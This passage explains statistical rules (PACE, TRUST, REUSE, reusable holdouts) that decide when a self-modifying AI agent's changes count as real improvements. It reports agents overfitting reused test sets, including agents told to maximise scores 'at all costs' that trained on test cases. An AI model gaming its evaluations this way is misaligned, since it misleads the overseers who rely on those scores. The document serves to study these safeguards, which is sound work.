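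Betting too much can make a better candidate fail the test. When the bet is half the wealth, the wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63% of disagreements. In the earlier example, a two-point gain with 10% disagreement means the candidate wins 60% of them, so the wealth would tend to shrink. The candidate would then pass less than half the time, even with unlimited cases.

Ramdas and colleagues explain that the best bet maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. For a candidate that wins 60% of disagreements, that bet is 20% of current wealth, and wealth then takes about 1,500 cases on average to reach 20. But to have an 80% chance of acceptance, the owner must be ready to run about 2,200 cases, compared with 1,550 for the fixed test.

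The owner rarely knows the win rate in advance, so Wu and colleagues split the starting wealth equally among bets of 10%, 25%, 50% and 75%, and add up the results. This protects against choosing a bad bet, but the test is slower than it would be with the best single bet. After 12 wins and three losses, for example, the combined wealth is only 9.4. Kotawala estimated that a test of this general kind needed 2.15 times as many questions as a fixed test on a large benchmark. If all the cases are already available and running them takes few resources, a fixed test is usually the better choice.

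The same method works for averaged scores. If X is the candidate's score minus the incumbent's on one case, a bet of size λ multiplies the wealth by 1 + λX. The owner must choose the bet for each case before seeing that case's result.

### The PACE experiments

ZayxShawn's PACE applies this e-process, with half the wealth on each bet, to agents that edit their own prompts. The agents used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and solved school mathematics problems. In each round, another language model proposed one edit. The acceptance rule used results on the same 40 cases in every round. A separate audit measured accuracy on 120 other cases, and an accepted edit counted as false if that accuracy did not rise.

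In the controlled setting, the original prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction, so removing it was a large and known improvement. In the random setting, there was no large improvement to find, and the models answered with some randomness. Results are averaged over five runs in the controlled setting and three in the random setting.

| Setting and model size | Edits accepted per run, greedy | False share, greedy | Edits accepted per run, PACE | Change in accuracy, greedy | Change in accuracy, PACE |
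|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled, 1.5B | 3.4 | 42% | 1.0 | +57 points | +57 points |
| Controlled, 3B | 3.0 | 30% | 1.0 | +54 points | +74 points |
| Random, 0.5B | 20.7 | 82% | 0.3 | −5 points | 0 |
| Random, 1.5B | 15.3 | 72% | 0.3 | −3 points | −1 point |
| Random, 3B | 13.3 | 100% | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |

In the controlled setting, PACE accepted the real improvement in every run and no other edits. The greedy rule also found the improvement but accepted other edits too. The 20-point difference between the rules for the 3B model is uncertain because the greedy rule's results varied widely between runs.

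A fixed paired test did as well as PACE in the controlled setting and accepted fewer than one edit per run in the random setting. The experiments therefore support requiring statistical evidence much more clearly than they support using the e-process in particular. PACE's main measured advantage was that it stopped early and used about 18% fewer test evaluations than the greedy rule. ZayxShawn writes that the fixed test did worse when the settings changed, but the published table for that comparison includes only PACE and the greedy rule.

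PACE was also very strict in these experiments. Reaching the threshold of 20 takes at least eight wins with no losses, which is a lead of 20 percentage points on a 40-case test. The improvement in the controlled setting was large enough to pass easily. When ZayxShawn used a milder harmful instruction, so that removing it gained about 18 points, PACE gained 14 points on average. The greedy rule gained all 18, although 17% of its acceptances were false. With only 40 cases, PACE would reject almost any candidate with a true gain of two or three points, so its very low acceptance rate in the random setting does not show that it can distinguish small gains from noise.

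The shares of acceptances counted as false are also approximate. With 120 audit cases, a real gain of one point can easily appear as zero or a loss. Accepted edits that change nothing also count as false, which may explain why the 3B model lost no accuracy even though every greedy acceptance counted as false. In the random setting, the audit ran the models at temperature zero, while the agents ran at 0.7, so it did not measure exactly the policy in use.

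The study has a single author, uses one family of models and one proposer, and covers only edits to prompts. The 5% guarantee applies to each candidate separately, not to a whole run, and does not cover the proposer's adaptation to the 40 reused cases. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) also uses a paired test that allows repeated looks at the results. It leaves open whether the guarantee still holds when an accepted edit changes the kind of cases the agent meets.

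### Demanding an improvement or tolerating a small loss

So far, the rule has required evidence that the candidate is better than the incumbent. This makes sense when the incumbent works well and switching has drawbacks. But if a candidate has other advantages, such as being cheaper or safer, the owner may only need evidence that it is not much worse. The owner then sets a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest loss they will allow, and accepts the candidate if the lower confidence bound on its gain is above minus that margin.

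The choice strongly affects how many test cases are needed, because that number depends on how far the true gain is from the value the rule must exclude. The table shows the number of cases needed for 80% power when the true gain is two points and the policies disagree on 10% of cases.

| Acceptance rule | Distance | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gain must exceed 1 point | 1 point | about 6,200 |
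| Gain must exceed zero | 2 points | about 1,550 |
| Loss must be less than 1 point | 3 points | about 680 |
| Loss must be less than 2 points | 4 points | about 390 |

With a margin, cases on which the policies agree also become evidence, because they make a large loss less likely. An e-process can count them by adding the margin to each difference before betting. If the margin is two points and the bet is half the wealth, each agreement multiplies the wealth by 1.01. About 300 agreements in a row would be enough to accept the candidate, even if it never beat the incumbent.

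The owner should fix the margin in advance, based on what the candidate offers in return. In a fixed test with 1,550 cases, 10% disagreement and a two-point margin, a candidate that is truly one point worse passes about a third of the time. That risk may be reasonable for a change that halves running costs, but such losses can add up, as with SEAL's tolerance.

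## Limiting false acceptances over a long run of changes

A 5% error level applies to a single candidate, but a self-changing system may test hundreds. Suppose an agent proposes 200 changes, none of which helps, and the owner tests each one on fresh cases at the 5% level. On average, ten will pass even though every test works as designed. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one useless change passes exceeds one half after 14 tests and reaches 1 − 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 99.996%, after 200.

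Most of these ten would be neutral rather than harmful, but even a neutral change may lengthen a prompt or alter behaviour that the score does not measure.

An owner can limit either the chance of making any false acceptance in the whole run (the *family-wise error rate*) or the average share of acceptances that are false (the *false discovery rate*). Limiting the false discovery rate allows some false acceptances, as long as enough of the accepted changes are real improvements.

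### A limit on making any false acceptance

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving mathematically that the rewrite is more useful than continuing unchanged. Such proofs are very hard to obtain for a complex system that learns from noisy data. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical certificate, which is evidence from fresh paired cases that the candidate scores higher than the incumbent. This standard is weaker because a certificate may be wrong and covers only the declared score, whereas Schmidhuber's proof had to account for the machine's whole future.

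To protect the whole run, they divide a total error allowance, δ, among the tests. Test number *k* gets the error level:

α_k = δ / [k(k + 1)]

With a total allowance δ of 5%, the first test has a level of 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. The level of test k is δ/[k(k + 1)], which equals δ/k − δ/(k + 1), so the levels never add up to more than δ, however many tests are run. The owner doesn't need to know the number of tests in advance.

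The proof adds up the risks from each test. If a useless candidate has at most an α_k chance of passing test *k*, whatever happened earlier, then the chance that any useless candidate ever passes is at most the sum of the α_k. Candidates may depend on earlier results, but each test must remain valid given those results, so it needs fresh cases. Failed and interrupted tests still use up their share of the total allowed risk, as in Ning and colleagues' audits.

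An owner who knows there will be at most 200 tests can instead run each one at the 0.025% level. The decreasing rule is more lenient than this for the first 13 tests and stricter afterwards.

A stricter level requires more cases. The table uses the earlier example of a true gain of two points, 10% disagreement between the policies and 80% power.

| Test | Error level | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
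| Single test | 5% | about 1,550 |
| First test, decreasing levels | 2.5% | about 1,950 |
| Tenth test, decreasing levels | 0.045% | about 4,300 |
| 200th test, decreasing levels | 0.00012% | about 7,700 |
| Any of 200 tests, equal levels | 0.025% | about 4,650 |

The 200th test's error level is about 40,000 times lower than an ordinary test's, but it needs only about five times as many cases. If the total error allowance were instead split equally among the 200 tests, they would use about 930,000 fresh cases, compared with 310,000 if each test were run at the ordinary 5% level.

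Later tests have stricter significance levels, so they lose power if they cannot use more comparisons. Wu and colleagues calculated this loss for a simulated candidate that wins 55% of comparisons, with at most 512 comparisons per test. Their betting test accepts this candidate 28.7% of the time at the 5% level, 4.6% at the level for the tenth test and 1.0% at the level for the 40th. These rates are low partly because the betting test is inefficient, but even the best possible test would accept the candidate only 14.6% of the time at the level for the tenth test and 4.0% at the level for the 40th.

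They also proved that, in this kind of simulation, a fixed limit on the number of comparisons per test means the system will eventually stop accepting changes, even if good candidates keep coming. Statisticians call the underlying loss of power alpha-death. The proof gives no useful estimate of when the system would stop. Larger tests can prevent this, but restarting with a new error allowance would void the guarantee for the whole run.

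### Whether the limit helped in experiments

Wu and colleagues first tested the rule on a program that calculates areas under curves. The system could change only the number of slices into which the program divides each area. It had seven options and there were 36 curves, so the researchers knew exactly how good each option was.

In each of 40 rounds, the system proposed moving the setting by one or two steps. The simplest rule accepted a candidate if it did better than the incumbent on eight sampled curves. Two other rules started with the same test, then required the candidate to pass a second one with up to 1,024 new samples. The table gives the results of 2,000 runs with the looser of two accuracy requirements.

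| Rule | Runs with any non-improving acceptance | Final success rate | Paired cases per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screen, then a 5% test for each candidate | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screen, then a limit on the whole run | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

The second test clearly prevented errors, but the limit on the whole run had no added benefit over an ordinary 5% test. The screen alone made more errors, yet its final success rate was less than two points lower, probably because the system could move away from a bad setting in a later round. With the stricter accuracy requirement, the screen alone made no errors and matched the success rate of the other two rules while using the fewest cases.

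A second experiment simulated a mixture of helpful, neutral and harmful candidates. With a 5% test for each candidate, 3.4% to 4.0% of the runs accepted at least one change that was not an improvement, depending on the settings. The limit on the whole run reduced this to between 0.15% and 0.20%. Almost all of the reduction came from rejecting neutral changes, because even the 5% test accepted a harmful change in at most one run in 2,000.

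The limit also made the system miss real improvements. When the largest available gains were small, it accepted 0.3 helpful changes per run, compared with 1.3 with the ordinary test. When those gains were large, it accepted about 5.0, compared with 5.4. It used more test cases and ended with a lower score in all four versions of the simulation.

The ordinary test's low error rate is consistent with the example of 200 useless candidates, because each simulated run had only about 12 neutral candidates and the screen removed more than two thirds of them. The observed error rate suggests that the second test then accepted only about 1% of the rest, well below its nominal 5%, so errors accumulated more slowly.

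Wu and colleagues also applied their rule to a real image classifier. The first candidate, trained further at a lower learning rate, won 3,941 comparisons and lost 954, so the rule accepted it. The next candidate gained 0.4 points on development images but won 401 fresh comparisons and lost 405, so the rule rejected it. On held-out images, the accepted change raised accuracy from 65.4% to 77.4%, and the rejected one would have added 0.04 points. An ordinary test at the 5% level would have made the same two decisions.

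The 2026 revision of the paper also withdraws certification from some acceptances reported in its earlier experiments, because the published confidence bounds did not support it.

### A limit on the share of acceptances that are false

The rule from Gao and colleagues, called TRUST, limits the *false evolution rate*, which is the average share of accepted changes that make the system worse by at least a stated tolerance. The owner chooses this tolerance, a budget for the false evolution rate and the number of rounds. If the rule spends the budget in equal parts, the error level in each round is:

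error level = (budget / number of rounds) × (1 + acceptances so far)

With a budget of 0.1 and 50 rounds, the level starts at 0.002. After four acceptances it is 0.01, so a candidate needs less evidence than at the start. When the limit is instead on the chance of any false acceptance, earlier acceptances do not make later tests easier.

The level can rise because one more bad change adds less to the share of bad acceptances when several changes have already been accepted. After four acceptances, a bad fifth one makes up at most a fifth of the final total. If its chance of passing is at most 0.01, it adds at most 0.002 to the expected share. Each of the 50 rounds can therefore add at most 0.002, so the total stays within the budget of 0.1.

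TRUST also lets a language model adjust how much of the remaining budget to use on each candidate. The model sees the candidate and the history, but not the results of the current test. The guarantee holds even if the model wastes the budget, because the rule fixes the level before the test and never uses more than remains. In one comparison, the final score was 44.9% with this adjustment and 43.8% without it, a difference smaller than the standard error of either figure.

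Gao and colleagues tested several acceptance rules on two language models and three benchmarks, with five runs of 30 rounds for each model-benchmark pair. They counted an acceptance as inferior if it did not improve the score on 300 held-out items. The first two columns of figures are averages over the six pairs.

| Rule | Inferior acceptances | Final gain | Scope of the rule's error limit |
|---|---|---|---|
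| Greedy | 45.59% | 23.6 points | None |
| PACE | 1.1% | 22.4 points | Each candidate |
| TRUST | 2.78% | 24.8 points | Share over the whole run |

TRUST accepted far fewer inferior changes than the greedy rule and ended slightly higher. Its largest fall from an earlier peak averaged 0.05 points, compared with 5.0 points for the greedy rule. PACE, which limits errors only for each candidate, had an even smaller share of inferior acceptances than TRUST, but its final gain was lower.

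The guarantee was much weaker than these results. The budget was 0.3 and the tolerance was ten points, so up to 30% of accepted changes, on average, could have lost ten points or more. The guarantee did not limit the share that lost less than that.

In tests on one of the six combinations, TRUST accepted nothing when the tolerance was zero. Raising the tolerance from 10 to 15 points left the average gain at 11.6 points but increased the share of inferior acceptances from 10% to 58%. The starting agents had deliberate flaws, such as an instruction to answer every question with the first title shown, so there were some large improvements to find.

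The experiment also included two rules based on Wu and colleagues' limit on the chance of any false acceptance. One accepted nothing and the other accepted three changes in 30 runs. These low counts are probably due to the choice of test rather than to limiting errors over the whole run. The second rule used a very conservative confidence bound, with at most 40 cases per round. Even with a total error allowance of 50%, ten times the usual figure, a candidate would have needed a measured lead of about 32 points in the first round and 52 in the last, by the standard formula.

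### The assumption about reused cases

TRUST's proof allows cases to be reused across rounds, but it assumes a limit on how much reuse can make a bad candidate look better than it is. The experiments drew 40 cases per round from a pool of 200, so nearly 90% of the pool had appeared after ten rounds. Almost all of the evidence from later rounds therefore depended on this assumption.

The researchers set the correction's strength, β, to 0.01. Their formula halves score differences, so this value allows for an advantage of two percentage points on reused cases. If the true advantage is larger, the guarantee may fail.

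Gao and colleagues chose β by hand and say they have no method for finding its exact value from data. In their tests, the rate of inferior acceptances was 23% when β was zero. Setting β to 0.03 eliminated them but reduced the gain from 11.6 to 7.1 points. These tests help with tuning β but do not show that the assumption is true.

Another of their experiments shows how large the advantage can get. A greedy agent reused the same 20 cases to generate and test changes. After ten rounds, its score had risen by 24.4 points on those cases but fallen by 2.2 on separate test cases. This test was deliberately harsh, and TRUST used a larger pool with changing samples. But TRUST's agents could also store past validation cases and their answers in memory, so a two-point allowance could be too small.

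### Small tolerated losses that add up

Limiting false acceptances does not stop small, permitted losses from adding up. Suppose an owner tolerates a loss of up to one point per change, and the agent makes ten changes that each lower the score by 0.8 points. Every change is within the margin, so none counts as a false acceptance, but the system has lost eight points. Drug researchers call this *bio-creep*, and it can happen when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the one before it.

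Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied this problem for diagnostic software. They measured sensitivity, the share of ill patients that the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients that it clears. A change was acceptable if it improved at least one measure and worsened neither by more than five percentage points.

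Their main remedy is to compare each candidate with every version approved so far, not just the current one. In the example with ten changes, after the second, the system would be 1.6 points worse than the original, which exceeds the one-point margin. With this rule, apart from testing errors, the system could never fall more than one point below its best approved version.

These extra comparisons do not require a stricter error level. Under the policy, the owner tests the candidate against the oldest version first and stops at the first failure. A bad candidate is wrongly accepted only if it passes the first comparison it should fail, and the chance of that is at most the error level. However, the owner must keep every approved version working and run it on the new cases.

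Feng and colleagues compared this policy with simpler ones in 50 repetitions of each simulation. In the first simulation, each candidate was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, with the measure that got worse alternating from one candidate to the next. In the second, the candidates improved for a while, then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The table gives the final sensitivity.

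| Candidate compared with | Steady deterioration | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Current version only | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Original version only | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| All approved versions | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| No changes allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% |

In the first simulation, comparing candidates only with the current version allowed bio-creep, while comparing them only with the original prevented it. But in the second simulation, comparing only with the original led to the approval of later candidates that lost earlier gains. Only comparing candidates with all approved versions worked well in both simulations.

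The policy also limits the expected number of bad approvals, but only within a moving window of time. The error levels of the tests in each window add up to at most 20%, and a test's share becomes available again once it leaves the window. The software can therefore keep changing without alpha-death, although errors may still accumulate over many windows.

A second policy allows more tests when the software makes real progress. A version becomes a *benchmark* if it proves better than the previous benchmark, and each new benchmark increases the error allowance. Feng and colleagues chose not to increase the allowance after ordinary approvals, because a developer could get these by switching back and forth between two versions that are each acceptable replacements for the other. TRUST seems vulnerable to this problem, because its error level rises after every acceptance, even if the accepted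 change made the system slightly worse.

Protection against bio-creep slows improvement. When every candidate was four points better than the current version, average sensitivity over the simulation was 75.3% with the first policy and 75.7% with the second. It was 77.1% with a policy that compared candidates only with the current version, and 79.0% with one that approved every candidate.

### When the population shifts

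These guarantees assume that a candidate that is better now will stay better. Feng and colleagues tested what happens when accuracy changes over time. When the accuracy of the candidates and the approved version rose and fell together, so that each candidate was always worse, the first policy still made few errors. But when a candidate could be better at some times and worse at others, the policy approved changes that soon became harmful. Final sensitivity was 63%, compared with 77% if the original version had stayed in place.

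They recommend checking that the ranking of versions is fairly stable before using their policies. They also suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

Wu and colleagues add that dividing time into periods and giving each a share of the error allowance does not solve the problem. This limits the number of errors only if each test's results still hold for the cases the system will meet next. A change in the population can also make an old acceptance wrong without any new test, and none of these rules detects that.

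### Whether to control the whole run

ZayxShawn argues that PACE's limit for each candidate is enough in practice. In the PACE experiments, a limit on the share of false acceptances was so cautious that it sometimes missed the one real improvement. ZayxShawn also objects that a fixed correction requires the owner to know the number of tests in advance, which is true of equal error levels but not of Wu and colleagues' decreasing levels.

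Gao and colleagues reply that a guarantee for each candidate does not protect the run as a whole. This is mathematically correct, but experiments so far give it little practical support. Limits for each candidate kept errors low in the comparisons by Wu and colleagues and by Gao and colleagues, although these lasted only 30 or 40 rounds. The tests were also conservative, so the results do not show what would happen over hundreds of rounds with a test whose error rate reaches the allowed 5%.

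Suppose a run tests 200 candidate changes, of which 20 are truly two points better than the current policy and 180 are neutral. Each test uses 1,550 fresh cases, and the two policies being compared disagree on 10% of cases.

| Rule | Good changes accepted | Neutral changes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 5% level for each candidate | 16 | 9 |
| 0.5% level for each candidate | 9 | 0.9 |
| At most 10% of acceptances false, equal spending | about 6 | 0.3 |
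| At most 5% chance of any false acceptance, equal levels | 3 | 0.05 |
| At most 5% chance of any false acceptance, decreasing levels | about 1 | 0.05 |

If neutral changes do no damage and are easy to undo, testing each candidate at the 5% level is the best choice here. The strictest rules would avoid accepting nine neutral changes but miss 13 or more real improvements. Levels that decrease over the run do worst because they use most of the error allowance on the first few tests, while good candidates arrive throughout. They would do better if the best changes came early.

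An owner who knows roughly how many candidates there will be can also choose a level for each test that keeps the expected number of errors low, as in the second row. This is much simpler than TRUST and can be strict enough for many uses.

Limiting false acceptances across the whole run matters more for tests of harm than for tests of improvement. Suppose 20 candidates each exceed the permitted rate of unjustified refunds, and each has a 5% chance of passing the refund test by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 64%. The owner could divide a small error allowance among all the refund tests and keep the ordinary 5% level for each test of improvement. The refund tests would then need more cases, but the tests of improvement would not lose power.

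## Reusing the same test set

Testing 200 candidates, each on fresh cases, can take hundreds of thousands of cases. Few owners have that many, so they often test every candidate on the same set. Later candidates can then adapt to that set, a problem called *adaptive overfitting*.

### How a test set wears out

Suppose a test set has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and the incumbent guesses every answer, so its true accuracy is 50%. An agent proposes 200 candidates that also guess at random. About half of them score above 50% on the test set by luck. The agent keeps these and builds a new candidate that answers each question by majority vote among them.

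The kept candidates score about 51.3% on average on the test set, and the majority vote adds up their small advantages. On new questions, the vote only combines random guesses, so its accuracy is 50%.

| Random candidates tried | Combined candidate's score on the reused set | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 55% | 50% |
| 200 | about 60% | 50% |
| 800 | about 69% | 50% |

Correcting for the number of tests does not prevent this. After 200 random candidates, the combined candidate would win about 300 disagreements with the incumbent and lose about 200, which gives a p-value of about 0.000005. Dividing a 5% error level equally among 201 tests gives a threshold of 0.00025 for each test, so the useless candidate passes easily.

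The correction fails because it assumes that a candidate no better than the incumbent is equally likely to win or lose each test case on which the two disagree. That assumption holds only if nobody used the test cases to choose the candidate. Here the agent built the candidate from earlier results on the same cases, which made it more likely to win those disagreements even if it was no real improvement.

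The agent needed to know only whether each candidate scored above 50%. It never saw a question or an exact score, so keeping the questions secret would not have helped. An agent that combines every edit that seemed to raise the score does much the same thing unintentionally.

### Limiting what each result reveals

In 2015, Dwork and colleagues proposed the *reusable holdout*, a mechanism that controls the analyst's access to the test set. When the analyst asks for a model's accuracy, the mechanism calculates it on both the training data and the held-out data. If the two figures are close, it returns the training figure, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out cases. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out figure with random noise added. It can return held-out figures only a limited number of times before the holdout is used up. The method comes from differential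 privacy, a way to publish statistics without revealing much about any one record.

Blum and Hardt's *Ladder*, from the same year, was designed for competition leaderboards. It reports a new, rounded score only when an entry beats the previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best. With a five-point margin in the guessing example, all 200 random candidates would usually get the same response, so the agent could not tell which ones to keep.

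Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use a general result that explains why such limits work. Suppose the final policy can depend on the test set only through a message, and there are M possible messages. The run could then have produced at most M policies, so it is enough to correct for M tests, however cleverly the proposer used the message. With probability 1 − δ, the final policy's score on *n* test cases is within this margin of its true score:

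margin = √[ln(2M/δ) / (2n)]

In the guessing example, 200 yes-or-no answers can form 2²⁰⁰ different messages. With 1,000 cases and δ at 5%, the margin is 27 points, so a score of 60% is no evidence that the combined candidate is better than guessing.

Bertran and colleagues also tested a simpler version of the Ladder, which reports only whether a candidate beat the best score so far and stops after 50 attempts or seven improvements. The margin depends on the logarithm of the number of answer sequences that could lead to a given improvement. About 14 million sequences could lead to the seventh, but with 5,000 test cases the margin grows only from 2.4 points at the first improvement to 4.7 points at the seventh.

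### REUSE and the possible histories of a run

Sun and colleagues turned this kind of counting into an acceptance rule called REUSE. Each round compares up to K candidates with the incumbent on the same test set. The proposer learns only which candidate, if any, was accepted, and may use any method and any other data.

The rule works because every sequence of decisions that the proposer might receive could be listed in advance. Once a sequence is fixed, the proposer's next candidates depend only on those decisions, its other data and its own randomness, not on the test cases, so an ordinary sign test is valid for each comparison on the list. The real run follows one of these sequences, so the owner is protected if the total error allowance covers all of them. TRUST, by contrast, has to assume a limit on how much reuse can make a candidate look better than it is.

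If the rule has accepted *p* candidates before round *t*, the error level for each comparison is:

level = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1)]

Here α is the total error allowance, and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which p of the t − 1 earlier rounds ended in an acceptance. The power of K is the number of possible combinations of the winners in those p rounds and the candidate now under test. The remaining factors divide α among the rounds and the possible numbers of acceptances.

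At round 20, after three acceptances and with eight candidates per round, almost four million comparisons are possible. If α is 5%, the level for each is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹². The smallest gain that the rule can reliably detect is roughly:

smallest gain = √[2d × ln(2/level) / n]

With 10,000 cases and 10% disagreement (*d* = 0.1), this is about 2.4 points. The candidate would have to win a little over 610 of the 1,000 disagreements, compared with 527 in a single test at the 5% level.

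The rule is strict, but it can save a lot of data. REUSE would need about 15,600 cases to have 80% power for a two-point gain at round 20, and it could use the same cases in every round. If the owner instead drew fresh cases each round and used Wu and colleagues' decreasing significance levels, divided among the eight candidates, the 20 rounds would take more than 100,000 cases in total.

The advantage shrinks as the history gets longer. At round 200, after 13 acceptances, the smallest detectable gain on 10,000 cases is more than four points. Sun and colleagues prove that some such increase is unavoidable for a broad class of rules that accept a candidate when its test statistic passes a threshold. If the threshold rises too slowly, a proposer that sees only the decisions can almost certainly force a false acceptance eventually by combining random tweaks that happen to suit the test set,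 as in the guessing example. The proof uses graded scores, so it does not strictly apply to every pass/fail test.

The guarantee also requires that the proposer receive no other information about the test set. It fails if an engineer reads the scores and then gives the proposer a hint, or if the proposer is a language model that saw the test cases during its original training. Bertran and colleagues raise the second problem for their own methods.

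### The REUSE experiment

Sun and colleagues tested the rule on a program that predicts the type of forest on a piece of land from 54 measurements. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model proposed up to eight changes, such as a different model type or learning rate. The researchers ran this 30 times with test sets of 2,000 cases and 30 times with test sets of 10,000. They measured true gains on 50,000 separate cases and counted an acceptance as false if accuracy on those cases did not rise.

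The table compares REUSE with three other rules. The false acceptances are totals over 30 runs, and the gains are averages in percentage points.

| Rule | Acceptances per run, 2,000 cases | False, 2,000 cases | Final gain, 2,000 cases | False, 10,000 cases | Final gain, 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of eight | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 | 71 | 7.19 |
| 5% test for each candidate | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 | 3 | 7.23 |
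| 5% divided equally among 1,600 tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 | 0 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 | 0 | 7.19 |

With 2,000 cases, about 19% of the changes the best-of-eight rule accepted were not real improvements, while REUSE accepted no such changes. The two methods' final gains were almost the same, so the false acceptances did little lasting harm here.

The comparison between REUSE and equal division is not entirely fair, because REUSE first tried its drafts on a separate development set of 20,000 cases and used the test set only when a draft was clearly ahead. In ten further runs, it used the test set about four times per run. For a fourth test after two acceptances, with one candidate at a time, the formula gives a level of 0.00007, split equally between the acceptance test and a bound on the size of the gain. The equal-division rule used a level of 0.00003 for every test, so the two rules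 required about the same evidence. REUSE probably gained more because it submitted larger improvements, averaging about 2.2 points each.

A variant of REUSE that used the test set in every round supports this explanation. It also made no false acceptances, but with 2,000 cases it accepted only one change per run. So an owner with a small test set would do better to collect improvements on development data and test them together, unless someone needs to know which of them helped.

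The equal-division rule also made no false acceptances, even though its proposer saw the test scores and the rule has no guarantee against adaptation. The experiment therefore does not show that an owner has to divide the allowance over all possible histories. A guarantee against adaptation matters more when the proposer exploits its feedback better than this small model did.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the test contributed anything beyond the development screen. They weakened the screen so that more bad candidates would reach the test, and ran REUSE ten times with 10,000 test cases. REUSE rejected all nine candidates that were not real improvements and accepted 47 that were. When they removed the test and accepted every submitted candidate, they made six false acceptances in the ten runs. The final gains with and without the test did not differ significantly.

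REUSE can also put a lower bound on the total gain without new data. With 2,000 cases, the true gain was 7.02 points. Adding up a separate bound for each accepted change gave a total bound of 0.92 points on average. Comparing the final version directly with the original gave a bound of 3.10 points, because it allows for sampling error once instead of at every step. With 10,000 cases, the direct comparison gave a bound of 5.33 points, and the true gain was 7.19.

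All of these results come from one prediction task with a table of numbers as input. No one has yet run such tests on coding agents or on systems that retrain their own weights.

### Why reuse often does less harm than theory allows

Some popular test sets have remained more reliable through years of reuse than the guessing example would suggest. Bertran and colleagues summarise two large studies from 2019. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures. Accuracy was lower on the new images, but models that did better on the old test sets mostly did better on the new ones too. Roelofs and colleagues found little evidence of substantial overfitting in more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a website where entrants see their scores on a public test set and the final ranking uses a separate one.

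Bertran and colleagues asked whether the same is true of AI agents that do the research themselves. They gave agents based on Claude Opus eight tasks, including image recognition and language modelling. On each task, an agent could test up to several hundred models on a reused set of at least 5,000 cases and see the score each time. Scores on a separate, untouched set rose along with the scores on the reused one.

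When the agents received a yes or no instead of a numerical score, they did as well or slightly better on all eight tasks. This suggests that they relied on coarse differences between approaches rather than small details of the test cases. An owner may therefore lose little by hiding the numerical scores, at least when the available improvements are large.

Their explanation is that successful approaches are simple enough to describe in a few words. To test this, they had a language model summarise each agent's best approach in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A new agent then received the summary and the training data, but no code and no access to the reused test set. It matched the original score, within a 5% tolerance, in 38 of 41 cases. New agents given an empty summary did only as well as the original agent's first attempt, so the summaries carried useful information.

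A short summary has little room for quirks of particular test cases, so a result that still holds after summarizing is unlikely to depend on them. The formal guarantee is much weaker, because it has to cover every possible string of 32 tokens. With 5,000 cases and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the margin is about 20 points.

Other researchers have suggested further reasons why reuse does so little harm. Mania and colleagues point out that competing models often give the same answers, so there are fewer real alternatives to distinguish than there are models. Feldman and colleagues show that overfitting is harder when each question has many possible answers.

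Schneider and colleagues re-analysed many automatic searches for good training settings and found that overfitting to the reused data was common and usually mild, but it sometimes left the chosen settings worse than the defaults.

Bertran and colleagues also produced overfitting on purpose by letting the agents read the reused test cases directly and telling them to maximise the score "at all costs". For some tasks, they also used smaller test sets or added wrong labels. The agents often trained on the reused test cases. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the score on the reused set was more than 10% better than on the untouched one.

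New agents working from 128-token summaries could not reproduce the score of any of the 38 overfitted checkpoints, and they failed on only six of the other 64. An owner with no fresh cases could treat such a failure as a warning sign, but the check requires a new training run, and the overfitting in this test was unusually blatant.

### Reused tasks in agent benchmarks

The reassuring results come from test sets with thousands of cases, but agents often learn from a few dozen tasks. Gao and colleagues' greedy agent, for example, improved only on the 20 cases it reused.

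*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that rewrite an agent's *harness* (the prompts, tools, memory and control program around a language model). It uses Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Earlier studies had reported final scores on the same tasks they used to search for better harnesses.

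When Wang and colleagues did the same with three language models, a single attempt with the rewritten harness succeeded 69.7% of the time on average, compared with 67.6% for the original. Counting a task as solved if any of the five attempts made during the search succeeded raised the success rate to 79.0%. But five attempts with the original harness solved 82.0% of tasks, so the apparent benefit of rewriting it came from having more tries.

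Wang and colleagues then divided the tasks, using 45 to rewrite the harness, ten to choose the best version and 34 for the final test. The original and rewritten harnesses both averaged 63.2% on the final 34. They conclude that the rewriting overfits severely, but the evidence for this is limited. The single-attempt gain on the tasks used in the search was only about two points, and 34 tasks are too few to show whether such a small gain carried over. If two harnesses disagreed on 20% of the tasks, a paired comparison with one run of each would have 80% power only for gains of about 18 points or more.

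In *RSIGym*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) let AI agents improve a smaller model by changing its training data, training settings and harness. In one of the largest gains, Claude Opus 5 raised the model's score on 100 software-repair tasks from 17.67% to 50.33%. But the agents could run the same tasks during development, and Meng and colleagues state that the scores are not held-out. Their audits checked the training data for test material, but this would not detect a harness that had adapted to the tasks through repeated scoring. The 33-point rise is probably not all overfitting, but the study cannot show how much of it would remain on new tasks.

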